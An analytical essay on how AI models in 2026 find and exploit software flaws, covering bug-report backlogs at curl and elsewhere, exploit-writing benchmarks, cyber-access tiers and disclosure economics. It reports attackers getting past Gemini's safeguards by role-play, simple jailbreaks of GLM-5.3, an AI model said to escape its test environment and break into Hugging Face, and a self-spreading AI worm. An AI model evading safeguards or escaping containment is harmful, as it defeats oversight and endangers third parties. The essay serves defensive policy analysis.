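| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
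|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | – | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between the last two dates, Claude produced about 174 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 20. At that rate, the firms would need more than four years to review the remaining 31,590, even if Claude found nothing else.

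Patching also lagged behind reporting. From May to November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them.

VulnCheck's broader conclusion that the findings are underwhelming is harder to support. VulnCheck notes that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs, but this is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because private reports are meant to get flaws fixed before attackers know about them.

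Its doubts about severity are better supported. In September, Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms Anthropic engaged gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of the cases they reviewed. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have. Maintainers have to decide what to fix first, so their ratings matter most for that decision.

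### What curl made of 45 reports

On 8 October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a service that skips the outside firms. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's capacity to check findings by hand is still the bottleneck. Projects that sign up get findings from Anthropic's strongest models as soon as a scan is finished, without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

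curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November it received 45 reports in a single email, about three months' worth at the 2025 rate. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of the flaws low and one medium. Four days later, VulnCheck reported that curl had published 34 of the reports and had decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. It had confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing nine.

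On 18 November, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gave the verdict on all 45 reports. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report described correct code as a flaw, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Most of the rejected reports described a real mistake, but curl's developers did not count it as a vulnerability because it was very unlikely to harm anyone. Stenberg says AI models try strange combinations of curl's many options that no real program would use. Some mistakes give an unexpected result every time, so a programmer would notice them at once. The developers have also raised the standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, partly because each one makes work for everyone who uses the library.

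Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something wrong with the code, close to the 94% that the outside firms confirm for Anthropic. Only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standard, below curl's average for reports in 2026. The firms' rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it does not show how many reports a maintainer will find useful.

The reports still took a lot of work. They were long. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to study the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

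OSS Scanner also helped Luna Tong of Anthropic find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, a use-after-free tracked as CVE-2026-92392. Curl fixed it in version 8.23.0, and it was probably the reason for that version's early release. A malicious server could in principle run its own code on the machine of anyone who uploaded a file to it. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely, because the attacker would need an upload of about the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system.

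### Help with the slow stages

curl's experience with AISLE, the company that found the OpenSSL flaws, was much better. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits its AI tools and engineers with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. AISLE's engineers also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. They took on part of the maintainers' work as well as adding to it.

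That is close to what maintainers ask for. Stenberg wants a report to open with a short paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem, and to include an input that reproduces it. AI tools now often supply the input but rarely the explanation. He also invites people to question curl's severity ratings, propose fixes, review other people's fixes and check the published descriptions. Linux's developers want a patch with the report.

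GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft tried filtering reports before they reached maintainers. In a pilot called MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. If there were 3,000 raw findings and each took 20 minutes to assess, maintainers would have spent 1,000 hours on them, compared with 33 hours for the 99 reports. Someone still has to check the raw findings, but that work no longer falls on the few people who can approve a fix.

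Red Hat, IBM's software subsidiary, is trying to speed up the later stages. Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that the project had fixed over 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries by October 2026. That is about 100 a month since it launched in June, roughly the rate at which maintainers have patched Anthropic's findings. IBM and Red Hat have backed the project with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers.

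Lightwell's premium service is for companies that cannot easily move to the latest version of a library. A customer reports a vulnerability in the exact version it uses. Red Hat judges how serious it is, writes a fix for that version and checks with the library's developers that the fix is acceptable. It then builds the corrected library and signs it, so that the customer can verify where it came from before installing. The service covers every stage from review to backporting, but only for paying customers. A small organisation using the same old version may still have to wait for a fix or make the change itself.

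At least four other coalitions appeared in the summer of 2026:

- Athena, from the security company Chainguard
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation
- the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, for the financial sector
- the Open Secure AI Alliance, from the chipmaker Nvidia

The US government announced its own programme, Gold Eagle, in July to collect reports and coordinate fixes. Chainguard's security chief said banks had contacted the company about flaws they had found with AI but were not equipped to fix. The coalitions could connect such organisations with people who can make the repairs. They could also remove duplicate reports before maintainers see them, but only if the coalitions share their reports with each other.

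While these groups try to speed up repairs, Anthropic is giving maintainers less time before it publishes a flaw. Its policy followed the usual convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. EconoTimes reports that the 30-day period will start in January 2027.

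A shorter window gives maintainers a reason to fix serious flaws first, and users learn sooner about flaws that others may also have found. But curl's usual eight-week release cycle is longer than either limit, so the team may need more early releases. In the OpenSSL example, where a report waits four and a half months, Anthropic would publish the flaw long before anyone had looked at it, unless the developers moved it to the front of the queue.

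### Fixes missing from released versions

Sometimes maintainers fix a flaw and users never receive the fix. Developers usually make changes in a project's main code, while most people run a released version that the developers keep as a separate copy, or *branch*. Someone has to copy each security fix to every release that the project still supports. With Git, this can take two commands (the names here are invented):

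```
git switch release-5.2      # go to the code of version 5.2
git cherry-pick 4f1c9ab     # copy the fix from the main code
```

If nobody does this, the next update to version 5.2 will still contain the flaw. If the surrounding code has changed since version 5.2 came out, the second command may fail, in which case a developer has to adapt the fix by hand and retest it.

Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched for fixes missing in this way and told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that the results numbered "in the thousands" and included serious flaws in well-known projects. Nisimi did not break the number down, and Orca sells security products, so the total is uncertain. The explanation given for the missing fixes is plausible, though. Copying fixes is largely manual work because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small teams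 tend to put new features first, and some have set up automatic copying that they do not use or that does not work properly.

Most of the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Their descriptions of the changes often included the security advisory's number, which helped Nisimi find the fixes. Attackers can search for the same numbers, so a fix that exists only in the main code can put users of the released version at greater risk than before.

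This check would suit a service with a narrow scope. Given a list of supported versions, a tool could check each version for every security fix and draft any that are missing for a maintainer to review. It would not need to find new flaws, but when a fix had to be adapted to a version, maintainers would again face the problem of judging AI patches.

Missing copies also make it harder to say how many users are protected. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, meaning that maintainers have released a fix, but the glossary requires only that "a patch has landed". Under the looser definition, some of the 629 fixes could still be missing from the versions people use.

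### Devices that nobody updates

A fix does not reach every device, even when it is in every supported version. AISLE (2026) estimates that curl runs on more than 30 billion devices, including household appliances and cars. Most of their owners have never heard of curl and cannot update it themselves. The manufacturer has to add the corrected library to the device's built-in software, test the new version and send it out, and the device then has to install it.

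If the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the model, this never happens, and the exposure window stays open for as long as the device is in use. If only 1% of those 30 billion devices were unsupported, a flaw in all of them would remain on 300 million, however quickly AI had found it and written a fix. Owners can disconnect the unsupported devices, put them behind equipment that blocks the attack, or replace them.

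## How attackers use the same capabilities

AI also helps attackers find unreported flaws and work out from a published fix how to attack machines that do not have it yet. It can do enough of the routine work for a small group to attack more targets at once.

### A zero-day that criminals probably developed with AI

Attackers search for unknown flaws in much the same way as defenders, but then build exploits instead of reporting the flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that groups linked to China and North Korea are particularly interested in using AI this way. To try to get past Gemini's safeguards, one group told it to act as a router security expert. Others experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerabilities that helps a model recognise similar mistakes, much as Chrome's developers gave their agent a record of past CVEs.

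The report, dated 11 May 2026, also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Prominent criminals had joined forces and planned to use it against many victims. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The attackers still needed a valid username and password.

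The flaw was a logic bug. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code on the assumption that certain cases were safe. Here is an invented example of that kind of mistake:

```python
def needs_second_check(user, request):
    if request.from_setup_page:      # assumed to be safe
        return False
    return user.has_two_factor
```

If an attacker can make a request look as if it came from the setup page, a stolen password is enough to log in. Like other logic bugs, this one doesn't cause a crash that a fuzzer could detect, but a model that reads the code can identify that the exception for the setup page defeats the purpose of the check.

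Google has high confidence that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the model was Gemini. The script contained textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have spotted the exception and then asked a model for the code.

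Google's analysts discovered the zero-day by studying exploits connected with the campaign. They told the tool's developers, which Google says may have prevented the attack. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits the discovery to Big Sleep, but Google's report and its short announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, mention the agent only as a general example of AI in defence. The case is therefore evidence for the value of watching attackers, but it does not show that an AI tool found the flaw before they did.

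### Exploits from published fixes

A security fix shows attackers where a program was wrong. For example, the correct patch to the invented `set_name` function rejects names of 16 letters or more. Anyone who compares the old and new code knows what to try on an unpatched machine. If the source code is secret, an attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which is much harder.

Writing an exploit for a flaw that had already been fixed used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

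Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much Claude models could speed up turning security fixes into exploits. They used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 fixes to the Windows kernel. The models received the changed lines of source code for Firefox, but for Windows they had only the compiled versions, some automatic analysis of them and Microsoft's public description of each flaw. A model first had to use the flaw to crash the old version, then turn the crash into a working exploit.

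| Model | Firefox: crashes | Firefox: exploits | Windows: crashes | Windows: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |

Mythos Preview wrote eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The median fix had been public for 19 days before Mozilla shipped it in a Firefox release, so an attacker could have had an exploit long before users could install the update.

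The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Such ratings are based on a human attacker with limited time, so administrators who use them to decide which updates can wait may need to reconsider that practice.

These exploits would not have been complete attacks. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user.

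In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet released to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a user simply visited a web page, the attacker could copy files from their computer. GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight* model, which means that anyone can download it. Attackers can run it on their own machines, where no company can refuse a request or close an account.

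An attacker would still have to get victims to visit that page. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) uses this example to argue that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In July, PentesterLab (2026) likewise thought that defenders still had an edge, because they can change their code every week while attackers have to find targets that have not updated. But it observed that attackers were reconstructing fixed flaws much faster than before.

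Mozilla has responded by releasing small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month, but a week is still far longer than the 12 hours Mythos Preview needed. Windows users wait longer because Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

### Fixing a flaw quietly

Open-source developers often agree to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement called an *embargo*. Some also put the fix into their public code without mentioning security, as curl did with its less serious flaws. Both practices depend on outsiders not discovering the flaw for a few days or weeks.

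Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks AI has made that unrealistic. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he describes fixing a *path traversal* flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. Such a flaw lets someone request files outside the folder a website is meant to share.

The report arrived privately. Madhavapeddy asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, to look for similar problems in the affected code. It found several, and his agent built an exploit for a test server in under a minute. He then posted the proposed fix publicly for review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that attempted the same attack.

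Those requests may have been a coincidence, since automatic scanners often try path traversal on web servers. The DeepSeek test is better evidence. The model worked from a rough idea of what to look for, without seeing the fix. An outsider might get the same idea from a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten copy of the code.

Madhavapeddy also cites an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when given their public descriptions and one (7%) without them. A full description reveals much more than a rumour, but the result shows how much easier exploitation becomes when a model is given information about where to look.

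tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, an issue of a security newsletter, summarises three responses that Madhavapeddy considers and the drawback of each:

- *Write the fix in a private copy of the project.* GitHub provides temporary ones, but they are cut off from the project's automatic tests, so a mistake in the fix is easier to miss.
- *Release every fix at once, as Chrome tries to do.* This suits a program that updates itself. A library may be part of a hundred products, and its developers cannot update any of them.
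- *Block the attack in the network until users have the fix.* Large cloud companies can do this for their customers, but an open-source project has no network that its users' traffic passes through.

A simpler response is to keep fewer secrets. In a message to a mailing list on open-source security, Stanley (2026) advises colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary, and to be careful about using shared AI services to work on a fix that is still secret. He also records a counterargument that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find a flaw with the same model is like saying that anyone can find anything with enough time and money. That argument, recorded in April, looks weaker after exploits that took a minute or cost $1,000.

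Some companies share embargoed fixes with paying subscribers or vetted members before the public learns of the flaw. They argue that attackers could turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, objects that this makes the security of open-source software increasingly dependent on subscriptions and memberships. Users outside these schemes get the fix last, when attackers may already be studying it.

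For serious flaws, curl's practice of adding the fix to its public code about 48 hours before a release may be a reasonable compromise. Everyone gets the update at the same time, and attackers have two days to study the fix instead of several weeks. Two days would still have been enough time for Mythos Preview to develop all eight of its Firefox exploits.

### More attacks at once

After building an exploit, an attacker has to find vulnerable machines, get in, reach the valuable data and avoid detection. People used to do most of this themselves, which limited how many victims a group could attack. Suppose an intrusion takes a skilled person 40 hours, and AI agents do everything except the decisions, which take four hours. The same person can then carry out ten intrusions in the time that one used to take.

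In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw signs that attackers were using these capabilities. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. A group with suspected links to China used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security firm. The agents recorded what they learned about the targets and chose some of their next steps themselves.

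*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, concludes that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion while people make only the critical decisions. It cites a July incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen also tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network. According to tl;dr sec, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both completed every stage of the attack.

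The newsletter also describes an experiment with a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The worm used open-weight models to decide how to attack each new machine, and it spread to 61.8% of a 33-machine test network in seven days. The models ran on the infected machines, so the attacker paid nothing to spread it further, and no AI company could have shut the models off. They were a year old, so such an attack does not need the most capable models.

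### What exploitation figures can show about AI

These experiments show what attackers could do with AI, but not how often they do it. The available figures on real attacks measure several different things:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero-days that Google's analysts saw attackers use in 2025 | 90 |
| Average time from patch to first exploitation, 2018–19 | About 63 days |
| The same average in 2024 | Below zero |
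| The same average in Google's *M-Trends 2026* report | −7 days |
| AI-discovered flaws that attackers had exploited, first half of 2026 | 14 of 1,061 |

Madhavapeddy quotes the three averages. An average of −7 days means that the first attack came a week before the patch on average, but most flaws may still have been first exploited after it. If attackers first exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it, the average would be −7 days. A few long-running secret attacks can therefore lower the average considerably.

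The average time to exploit fell below zero in 2024, about two years before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. AI may have helped some attackers earlier, but it is unlikely to explain most of the fall from 63 days. The 90 zero-days of 2025 also predate Mythos Preview, so they are more useful as a baseline for later years than as a measure of AI's effect.

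None of these series records how an attacker found a flaw or wrote an exploit. Google could link the May zero-day to AI because the script was full of explanatory comments, which a more careful criminal would have deleted. The counts also include only detected attacks, so better detection can raise them even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Attackers now sometimes try to exploit a flaw within a day of its announcement. With marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, they tried nine hours after the developers announced a flaw, although nobody had published an exploit. With Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, they took 20 hours. They may have used AI, but a skilled person can sometimes exploit a simple flaw in a day without it.

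Measurements of how quickly attackers exploit a vulnerability also depend on the starting date. The maintainer of the file-copying program rclone, quoted by Willison (2026), says GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. He has to release fixes before the number arrives. If an analyst counts from the publication of the CVE entry, attackers will seem to have become about three weeks faster even if their speed has not changed.

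The 1.3% share in the last row of the table comes from VulnCheck. Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that this is about the same as the share for vulnerabilities in general. Attackers do not seem to prefer flaws that AI discovered. But the figure covers only flaws that AI is known to have found. It excludes flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, as well as exploits that AI wrote for flaws discovered by people.

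### Who can use the strongest models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start over attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who are not committed to using them safely. The company's publicly available models have safeguards that block most security work, because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker.

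Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the original arrangement on 6 October with three tiers for approved users. Todd gives the conditions, along with results from a test of how well each tier's safeguards block attacks that involve several stages:

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Attacks blocked in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Anyone | Ordinary use; most security work blocked | All |
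| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also authorised test attacks | None of 50 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Fewest restrictions | Not given |

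With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as with no safeguards. This tier therefore depends mainly on Anthropic choosing trustworthy organisations and monitoring them, although it still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware. The US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, which existing Glasswing members receive. OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them fuller access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

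### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get one that is about as good. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. In October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

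An earlier comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap has grown since. The gap is shorter for general ability, where *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated it at 93 days on 3 December.

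Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A lag of six to seven months on Epoch's index would put it level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced in April, so it was probably still the weaker of the two. Even so, it could build the Firefox exploits, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats its arrival as the end of the head start for defenders with access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai also gave selected security partners a much shorter head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to hold back the public release for two weeks. If it kept to that plan, defenders with Mythos Preview had less than five months.

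The Glasswing partners included in a survey reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical. But fewer than half of those partners disclosed how many they had patched. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

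### Objections to restricting access

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to keep these abilities from attackers. The later estimates suggest this was somewhat premature, since a gap of several months remained. Lambert questions how much harm the restriction prevented. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of the disaster some people had predicted if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in their severity.

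At the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October", Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. A few months without a disaster is only modest evidence, because attackers need time to build new tools into their work and victims may not discover an intrusion until much later.

Restrictions can also keep out the people they are meant to help. Claude Fable refused to examine a library Madhavapeddy himself maintains because he did not have special access, so he turned to DeepSeek. An attacker could have gone straight to DeepSeek. Large organisations, meanwhile, had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

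The October rules partly address this objection. Maintainers and small utilities can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to reply within a few days. It also offers open-source projects free scans through OSS Scanner. A maintainer who applies only after a serious report arrives may still lose several days, and a newcomer may have no record of reported flaws to show.

Attackers can also get access to closed models. Google found criminals using automated sign-ups and resold access to obtain anonymous premium accounts, often by abusing free trials. Others disguised their requests, as the group that used the router story did. Google closes the accounts it finds, but the attackers can open new ones.

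Safeguards still make misuse harder. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and none of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Their results also don't show how the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker, who would try more than simple techniques. A company that runs a closed model can also watch for misuse and improve its safeguards when someone gets past them. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot make them install a safer version.

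## What decides whether hardening outpaces attack

Attackers can now write some exploits in hours instead of weeks. How much this harms an organisation depends largely on how quickly it installs fixes.

### The window after a fix becomes public

Once a fix is public, attackers can study it and owners can install it. For a given machine:

exposure window = days until installation − days until an exploit exists

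The window of exposure is the time an organisation takes to install a fix minus the time attackers take to write an exploit, or zero if the organisation is faster. If an organisation takes 30 days to install fixes and attackers take 40 days to write an exploit, the window is zero. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the window grows to 29 days, even though the organisation installs fixes as quickly as before.

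The table shows what further changes would do. All the numbers are invented.

| Next change | Days to install | Days to exploit | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1 | 29 days |
| Attackers need an hour, not a day | 30 | 0.04 | Almost 30 days |
| A new safeguard doubles the work of writing an exploit | 30 | 2 | 28 days |
| AI drafts the patch in an hour, not a week | 30 | 1 | 29 days |
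| The organisation installs fixes within a week | 7 | 1 | 6 days |

Only faster installation can do much to shorten the period between a patch's release and its installation, when attackers can exploit systems that haven't been updated. Attackers can gain little more time in this period, because the time they need to start exploiting a flaw is already close to zero. Developing the patch faster shortens only the earlier period, when the flaw had no fix.

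The delay in installing a fix runs from the day the fix becomes public, which may be well before its release. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, the median fix had been public for 19 days before users could get it. A user who installed the release three days later would have received the fix 22 days after it became public, and would have been exposed for 21 of those days if attackers took one day to build an exploit. If every fix went out in the next weekly update, the same user would be exposed for at most nine days.

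Averages can also hide the slowest machines. Suppose an exploit exists after one day, 900 of an organisation's 1,000 machines install the fix after 7 days, and the other 100 install it after 90. The 900 machines are exposed for 6 days each, or 5,400 machine-days. The 100 slow ones add 8,900. Updating the slow machines after 30 days instead of 90 would remove 6,000 machine-days, more than the total exposure of the other 900.

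### Rescorla's doubt about looking for flaws

Every published fix gives attackers a chance to study the flaw and exploit it on unpatched systems, so finding more flaws also gives attackers more opportunities. Rescorla made this objection in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* in 2004, long before AI tools could search for flaws.

Imagine a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the developer publishes a fix and attackers exploit machines that don't have it yet. Call the cost of those attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher says nothing, there is a probability *p* that an attacker finds the flaw independently. That attacker uses it in secret for a while, at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until somebody notices and the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if:

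*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

The next table gives the value that *p* must exceed in four invented cases.

| Case | *C*<sub>pub</sub> | *C*<sub>priv</sub> | Reporting pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Faster exploits double the damage after publication | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Automatic updates prevent most of that damage | 10 | 50 | 17% |
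| Secret attacks become much more harmful | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Rescorla recognised that whether hardening outpaces attack depends on how quickly defenders patch and how quickly attackers develop exploits. AI has strengthened the objection to vulnerability discovery by speeding up exploit development, while automatic updates weaken it.

AI may also make secret attacks more harmful. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW combined three flaws into an exploit that let a web page run programs outside Chrome's sandbox. This took XBOW six days, while its previous attempt had taken two months. By XBOW's own estimate, a team of four needed six to nine months before language models. Google paid $250,000 for the exploit, which is good evidence that it worked.

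To estimate *p*, the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw as the researcher, Rescorla looked at how quickly people found flaws. If searching uses up the supply of flaws, discoveries should become rarer as a program ages. Data on four operating systems showed no clear decline, and neither did most of the evidence from a larger set of 1,391 vulnerabilities. If the supply is practically endless, *p* is very low.

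Even the interpretation of the data most favourable to searching for flaws gave them a half-life of about two and a half years. At that rate, attackers might eventually find every flaw, but most people would rather be attacked later than now. If they value next year's losses 3% less than this year's, secret attacks must add about 12% to the total damage for reporting flaws to be worthwhile.

Rescorla noted one way to keep patches from helping attackers, which was to fix flaws without revealing them. That seemed possible for closed-source programs, whose developers could hide security fixes among other changes. It looks less promising now that Claude Mythos Preview has built exploits from compiled Windows updates.

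### The reply from OpenBSD

The database Rescorla used often recorded only recent versions of a program as vulnerable, so it was hard to tell when a flaw had first appeared. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter instead dated flaws from the source code. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security high priority.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already present in the first version studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, one fewer than the total.) A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, leaving about 42 unfound. This is evidence that searching does reduce the number of old flaws left, but slowly. Half of the old flaws reported took at least 2.6 years to find.

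In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

A fall in reports could also mean that people were not looking as hard, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure effort. The number of flaws found can depend heavily on effort. After Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL, for example, people found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in it by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known flaws may mean only that nobody has looked hard. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws therefore applies to the search methods of 2005 and doesn't predict what an AI model would find in the same code.

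### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Heartbleed went unnoticed for years, and then Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* examined how often different people find the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws credited to outside researchers, at least 14 had two or three independent discoverers.

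Two larger studies followed in 2017. The research organisation RAND studied zero-days that one group had stockpiled for its own use. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicates among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL. The RAND figures here come from CyberScoop.

| Study | Flaws studied | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Flaws reported to Microsoft | 7.7% while Microsoft prepared the fix |
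| RAND | A secret stockpile | 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws reported to software developers | 12.7% overall: Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14%, Android 21.9% |

The results differ partly because they cover different kinds of flaws. A group that wants to use a flaw in secret has reason to prefer one that others will miss, whereas several people may hunt for the same flaw if a company pays for reports. The results also cover different periods. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

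Rediscoveries are also easy to overcount. Herr and colleagues lowered their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. In Chrome's records, many supposed rediscoveries were duplicates created by Google's testing system or repeated reports from one person.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual. RAND also measured how often secret flaws became public, so its method would have missed cases where two attackers kept the same flaw secret. None of the three studies therefore measures *p* directly, but all suggest that it was well below 67% within a year.

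### When both sides use similar models

Simon (2004), in *Re: Is finding security holes a good idea?*, quotes Rescorla asking why obvious errors survive for years in popular programs if two people who check the same code find the same bugs. One possible answer is that few people ever check most code carefully. AI changes that, because a model can read every file and anyone can run it again.

Ozment listed the use of similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. Attackers and defenders can now use the same open-weight model on the same public code. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, and 20 groups of attackers each use it once. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the model always misses the same things, the probability stays close to 10%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, but it could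 easily be far above the rediscovery rates of 2017.

Different defenders appear to be finding some of the same flaws. Linux's developers complained of duplicate reports from people using the same AI tools, and maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws Anthropic found before Anthropic reported them. Nobody has comparable figures for attackers, because attackers do not report what they find.

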